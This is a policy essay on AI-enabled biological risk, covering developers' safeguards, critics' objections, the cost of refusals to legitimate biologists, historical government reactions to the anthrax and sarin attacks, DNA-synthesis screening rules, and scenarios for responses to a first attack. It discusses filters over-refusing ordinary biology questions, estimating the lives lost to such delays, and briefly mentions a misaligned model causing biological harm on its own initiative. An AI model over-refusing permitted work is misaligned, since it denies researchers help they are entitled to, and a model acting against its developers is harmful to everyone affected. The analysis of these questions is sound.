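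AI companies may also plan around biology because a few founders worry about plagues, as Amodei clearly does. But when Anthropic looked at the published safety frameworks of leading AI developers in July 2025, all of them mentioned biological risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows that Elon Musk's company also tests for it. One founder's beliefs can't account for all of that directly, though they could have spread. OpenAI credits Meta with influencing its five criteria and says that some of its safety reports follow Anthropic's example. To the extent that the companies copied one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it separately.

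Marketing is a poor explanation for AI companies' biological safeguards, which use computing power and sometimes refuse requests from paying customers. It also doesn't explain why Google reported that its model would help attackers little, or why Anthropic published a laboratory trial in which Claude made no measurable difference. Cynics suspect marketing because a company that warns its model might help someone make a plague is also telling customers that the model is powerful. Public image may well affect how companies word their warnings, and caution can improve a company's reputation. NTI's *Risky Business*, for example, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as "High" without definitive evidence.

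### The critics

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on how AI might increase biological risk. It describes much of that research as speculative or weak in its methods, and concludes that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is out of date because it predates the models of 2025 and 2026. The criticism of the evidence is less dated, because the largest laboratory trial since then found no clear benefit to novices, and Drew Endy still thinks that models like Claude have had a limited net effect.

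Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded the recollections of people who worked in Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. For example, an expert who assessed plans that biologists had written with Claude Mythos Preview said the model suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure". This is a good reason to doubt that today's models can reliably coach a novice, but it weakens as models make fewer mistakes.

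The companies agree with their critics that nobody has demonstrated the danger. But OpenAI says it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a public post that releasing ChatGPT agent without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The companies and their critics therefore disagree less about the evidence than about what a company should do without proof. Critics want proof of danger before they accept the drawbacks of restrictions, while the companies want good evidence that a model is safe before they release it without safeguards.

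The companies' caution makes sense in terms of expected loss, because the worst outcome of being too relaxed is far worse than the worst outcome of being too careful. But the thin evidence is a problem for the companies too, because they can't tell how much good their safeguards do without knowing how much the models would help an attacker. A company that relies on precaution has a duty to keep looking for better evidence, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have supported laboratory studies.

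Critics also complain that attention to a hypothetical plague draws attention away from harms that are already happening. People use AI for fraud, hacking and political manipulation, and the known terrorist plots involving chatbots have mostly been about bombs and other conventional weapons. Anthropic replies that it invests considerable resources in these problems too, and OpenAI says that its safeguards cover many harms too small for its framework. Neither reply includes a breakdown of spending, so outsiders can't tell whether biology takes money from other work or adds to the total. Counting expected deaths also favours biology, because most victims of fraud and manipulation don't die.

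Some people who worry about extreme risks also think the companies' priorities are wrong. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the document, hacking is the only category in which a high rating triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions. A "High" rating in biology triggers security measures and safeguards against malicious users. These measures address the usual fear of a terrorist using a chatbot, but they give less protection against a model that causes biological harm on its own initiative.

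### The cost to legitimate biologists

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed practical help on biological topics that could serve both medicine and weapons, which the company acknowledges include work on vaccines and drugs. It prefers to give the public general explanations that an expert can build on but a novice can't follow step by step. This is a sensible compromise for someone who wants to understand a paper, but it is less useful to a virologist whose experiment has failed, because the company most wants to withhold troubleshooting help from novices. Anthropic also admits that its filters sometimes affect legitimate questions, and the CDC had this problem during the cruise-ship outbreak.

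Mistakes like these are unavoidable when nearly all users are harmless. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology, ten of them want to make a weapon, and a filter stops nine of the ten. If the filter also blocks 1% of everyone else, it will refuse about 10,000 harmless people, or more than 1,100 for each dangerous person it stops.

The expected-loss calculation should also include the harm from these refusals. Suppose a vaccine would save 10,000 lives a year. If restrictions delayed it by one month, about 830 more people would die. That is more than the 600 expected deaths in the earlier example of a model with a 5% chance of being a capable coach. Most refusals will cause nothing so serious, and a scientist can often find the answer elsewhere. But nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total harm, so it is easy to overlook.

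The companies' main solution is to give people they trust fuller access. Under OpenAI's programme, approved customers can get detailed answers about research that could also be misused, but the model still refuses to help with weapons. OpenAI also pays for some biodefence developers to use GPT-Rosalind. Axios reports that Google is expanding access for trusted researchers and governments.

This should help scientists at well-known institutions. It will probably help students, small companies and laboratories in poor countries less, because they may find it harder to prove that they can be trusted. Credentials are also a poor guide to a person's intentions, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed a credential check.

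## How governments would probably respond to a first attack

AI companies chose most of their biological safeguards themselves. After an attack, governments would probably take over some of those decisions. Their reactions to earlier attacks are the best available guide to what they would do.

### What earlier attacks changed

Letters containing anthrax reached American newsrooms and Senate offices in September and October 2001. On 26 October President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which, among other things, made it a crime to hold a dangerous biological agent without a peaceful purpose. A second law, in June 2002, required laboratories to register the most dangerous pathogens they held and had the FBI check the people who worked with them. Civilian biodefence spending rose from a few hundred million dollars in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002. In 2004 Congress set aside another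 $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and treatments.

Five deaths would not normally have this effect, but the first anthrax letters were posted a week after the attacks of 11 September, and Congress was responding to both.

In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that biodefence was drawing research away from diseases that make far more people ill. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that high-security laboratories had multiplied and that no agency was responsible for tracking them. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence insider, carried out the attack, the country's response greatly increased the number of people with the kind of access he had.

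The new rules didn't stop the research. In 2010, Dias and colleagues studied papers on anthrax and Ebola and found that the field had grown since 2002, but that each paper cost roughly two to five times as much public money as before. The rules may not explain the whole increase, because researchers may also spend money less carefully when their field suddenly receives a lot of it. Coordination remained poor too. In February 2026, War on the Rocks complained that 15 federal agencies shared biodefence work and that no single body coordinated it.

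Japan also acted fast. When Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, making sarin was not in itself a crime there. A law on chemical weapons followed on 5 April, though officials had probably drafted much of it already, since Japan had signed the international treaty against such weapons in 1993. A shorter law of 21 April banned making, holding or releasing sarin. Parliament later tightened the supervision of religious organisations, and in 1999 it let the authorities monitor groups that had committed mass murder. Critics worried about religious freedom and civil liberties, though in 1997 an independent commission had refused the government's request to outlaw the cult.

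Parliament had not banned sarin after Aum's attack in Matsumoto nine months earlier. For much of that time, the police had suspected a local man who had called for help and whose wife was among the worst injured. Japan was also slow to respond to Aum's failed anthrax attack in Tokyo in 1993. It did not put strict controls on who could hold dangerous pathogens until it revised its infectious-diseases law in 2006.

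In 1995 an Ohio man bought plague bacteria by mail without a good reason to want them. He harmed nobody, but the next year Congress ordered controls on the transfer of dangerous pathogens. The Rajneeshees had made several hundred people ill in the United States in 1984 without prompting any comparable law. The number of victims is therefore a poor predictor of what governments do. It seems to matter at least as much whether somebody can point to a culprit and an obvious gap in the law.

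### Measures already under way

Governments in a hurry tend to use existing proposals, as Japan apparently did with its chemical weapons law. The most advanced proposal in 2026 is to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a company or print it on a benchtop machine in their own laboratory. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his check orders. They compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack calls the system "largely an honor system", because a company that skips these checks saves money and may win the order.

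Screening DNA orders against a list of known threats works best when the threat is already on the list. AI tools can propose dangerous sequences that look unfamiliar, and ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) mentions researchers who demonstrated this problem and then patched the gap. Screening also can't catch people who get a pathogen or toxin without ordering DNA, as the Rajneeshees, Aum and the sender of the anthrax letters did.

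The United States has moved slowly towards compulsory screening of gene synthesis orders. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. The government issued its first comprehensive guidance in 2010, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In 2024 it required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules.

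The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders with software tested by NIST, a federal standards agency. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that the screening software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

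Companies, individuals and laboratories without federal money are exempt, which is a serious weakness against a lone attacker. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, quotes American experts who welcomed the policy but had reservations. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought some of the wording was vague and expected a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety staff. Drew Endy doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen.

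Congress could close the largest gap by making all DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require this, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has a similar bill. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a 3 June open letter calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. FAI, one of the letter's organisers, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that leaders of American companies that make DNA signed too. The bill could pass within weeks of an attack because it is already written, has supporters in both parties and covers an industry that wants to be regulated.

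The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening, as *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses. The paper suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

The British government is funding research through its £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more to the lab. It is supposed to use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and to make sure AI doesn't help anybody build a biological weapon. If the companies pay in full, two-thirds of the lab's money will come from developers whose models it may have to criticise, so its independence will need protection.

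The White House also issued a newer policy on risky research in July 2026. It treats some work as too dangerous to pursue, including certain gain-of-function experiments, and makes scientists, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risks, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). After an accident, officials could extend it to more kinds of experiment without waiting for Congress.

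The United States has fewer rules to build on for AI models themselves. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) notes that no federal framework requires developers to assess biological risk before they release a model. The Belfer Center adds that there is no comprehensive system of outside audits, incident reports or powers to stop a release. Congress would have to create such a system during the crisis, or make parts of the voluntary White House accord that leading AI companies signed in 2026 compulsory.

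### Plans made in advance

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy with nine measures, on the principle that different measures may stop different kinds of attacker. The judgements in the table's last column about what a government could do after a shock are not RAND's.

| Aim | RAND's measures | How quickly a shocked government could act |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open models and checks on who may use sensitive systems | Months for new models; copies already downloaded stay in use |
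| Limit access to materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Months, because the bills exist |
| Detect misuse | Two: monitoring the use of AI models in real time, and sharing warning signs | Months to order it, longer to make it work |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks | Years |

A person with little money or training may give up if he can't get materials or information. Groups with a strong ideology are also fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, according to ScholarPeer's summary of the strategy. A government with a weapons programme can get round most restrictions, but it might hold back if it expected others to trace the attack or contain the outbreak.

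Sharing warning signs matters because an AI company, a DNA supplier and a police force may each see something that looks harmless alone. If each sign appeared in one innocent project in 20, and the signs were independent, all three would appear together in one in 8,000. Real signs are not independent, since a vaccine researcher might well produce all three, but even a weaker effect would help investigators decide whom to look at first.

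The strategy was designed only for attacks about ten times as bad as COVID-19 or worse, not for the poisoning or local release that would probably come first. Its hardest measures would take more than four years to build, and public attention after a small attack is unlikely to last that long. An attack can speed up a vote in Congress but can do little to speed up the collection of reference samples for tracing an outbreak.

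In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) wants governments to agree before a crisis on what would make them act. He gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already chosen sustained spread between people as the trigger. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed nothing unusual, so he advised waiting.

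For AI, he proposes three triggers and a response to each:

1. Somebody without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgement. The response is independent testing of models before release.
2. Somebody orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a supplier or sends it to an automated laboratory. The response is watermarks and other ways to trace what biological design tools produce.
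3. There is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The response is more screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

None of these triggers requires anyone to be hurt, which is the proposal's main strength, but they are vaguer than the one for bird flu. Experts could argue for years about whether AI had "substantially" reduced the need for experience, given how much they disagree about the Active Site trial. The tracing tools meant as a response to the second trigger would also have to exist before it, because nobody can reliably recognise an AI-generated sequence without them. Google DeepMind has shown an early watermark for proteins, according to Hindustan Times, but a watermark helps only if the attacker uses a tool that adds one.

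### Four possible first events

The next table and the reasoning below it are inferences from these precedents and proposals. There seems to be no published forecast of how governments would react in each case. "Licensing" here means that a developer needs the government's permission to release an advanced model.

| First event | Licensing | Limits on open-weight models | Duty to report users | Restrictions on research |
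|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack, clear AI help | Possible | Likely only if the attacker used one | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Small attack, doubtful AI help | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Laboratory accident | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very likely |
| Mass-casualty attack | Likely | Likely | Very likely | Likely |

Suppose a man poisons six people, and the police find months of conversations in which a chatbot corrected his mistakes. The public would want to know why the company hadn't told anyone, and members of Congress have already proposed laws on reporting. A reporting requirement is still not certain, because US law left companies to decide whether to report even after several plots involving chatbots and conventional weapons. But poison and disease frighten people in a way that familiar weapons do not, and the gap in the law would be as easy to explain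 as the one in Ohio.

A badly written reporting duty could swamp the police, because companies would report almost everything if they faced penalties for staying silent but none for reporting too much. Congress might pass the DNA-screening bill at the same time because it is ready, although screening would not have prevented a poisoning with a plant toxin.

If the man had used an open-weight model, governments would turn their attention to the people who released it. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that developers cannot enforce safety controls on a model once it is out, so a law could cover only future releases. If only the United States limited releases, people could still download models from other countries.

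If AI's role in the attack were unclear, governments would most likely hold hearings and make promises rather than pass new laws. The AI company would deny responsibility while investigators studied what AI had contributed, and legislators would see no obvious gap in the law to close. The nearest precedent is the sarin attack in Matsumoto, after which the police suspected the wrong person and the law stayed the same until the next attack. Governments could instead pass laws quickly if a newspaper published an alarming conversation with the AI before investigators had finished, because politicians might then treat AI's role as settled.

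A laboratory accident would draw attention to biologists. In 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. That pause lasted three years even though nobody had fallen ill, so an accident that killed people would probably lead to a wider one. AI companies might face no new duties unless the laboratory's records showed that a model had designed the virus. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts rehearsed responding to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

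An attack that killed many people could make almost any of these measures politically possible, including some that few people now support. If it killed 300 people in one place and the culprit was known, governments might pass laws within weeks, as Japan did. They would probably ask AI companies to withdraw or restrict models immediately, and most companies would find it hard to refuse. Licensing would take longer, because someone would first have to decide which models need a licence and who is competent to test them.

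An epidemic might lead to slower and less focused action. Governments would spend the first months on hospitals, vaccines and travel, while experts argued about where the disease came from. Even an enormous death toll does not guarantee better preparation. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a programme of about $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress never funded most of it. The response would probably be stronger if investigators could quickly show that somebody had released the disease deliberately, because an attack would cause more anger than a disease of uncertain origin.

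### Overreaction and forgetting

Biologists have good reason to fear an overreaction. The data that could be used to train a dangerous design tool are often the same data that scientists need for vaccines, and a frightened government could restrict far too much of them. Guerra, who led RAND's work on the nine measures, acknowledges in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that restricting data could slow research that saves lives. She told Owens, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that she would prefer tiers of access that still let legitimate scientists use the riskiest data. This would be better than a general ban, but small laboratories would again have the most trouble proving that they are legitimate.

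Laws are also slow to correct. When Anthropic's filters blocked too many ordinary biology questions in 2026, an update in August cut the false blocks by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times. A legislature that made the same mistake might take years to fix it. The new American policy on DNA screening calls for a review at least every four years, and NTI suggests that a law be reviewed every two. Emergency restrictions on research should lapse even sooner, perhaps after a year, unless the government can show they are needed.

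History supports the fear that governments would forget a small attack at least as strongly as the fear that they would overreact. The Rajneeshees' attack changed little, and the Matsumoto attack was not enough to make Japan ban sarin. Governments can also easily cut spending on defence against rare events in a quiet year, and NIST's new duties depend on whether money is available. Governments are more likely to forget than to overreact if the attack is small and AI's role is doubtful, but overreaction is more likely after a mass-casualty attack, at least in the first year.

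Governments can make both mistakes after the same attack. Japan banned sarin within five weeks but left dangerous pathogens loosely controlled for another 11 years. After an AI-assisted poisoning, a government might impose strict rules on chatbots and do nothing about epidemics, although an epidemic could kill thousands of times as many people.

Some measures avoid much of this problem because they are useful whatever caused the outbreak. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, and War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that defence against such viruses depends mainly on being able to stop pandemics of viruses we already know. A government could begin this work without settling whether AI was to blame, and it would not restrict researchers. However, it would do little for the victims of a toxin or nerve agent. The first attack is most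 likely to use one of these, which would make it a weak argument for funding the work.
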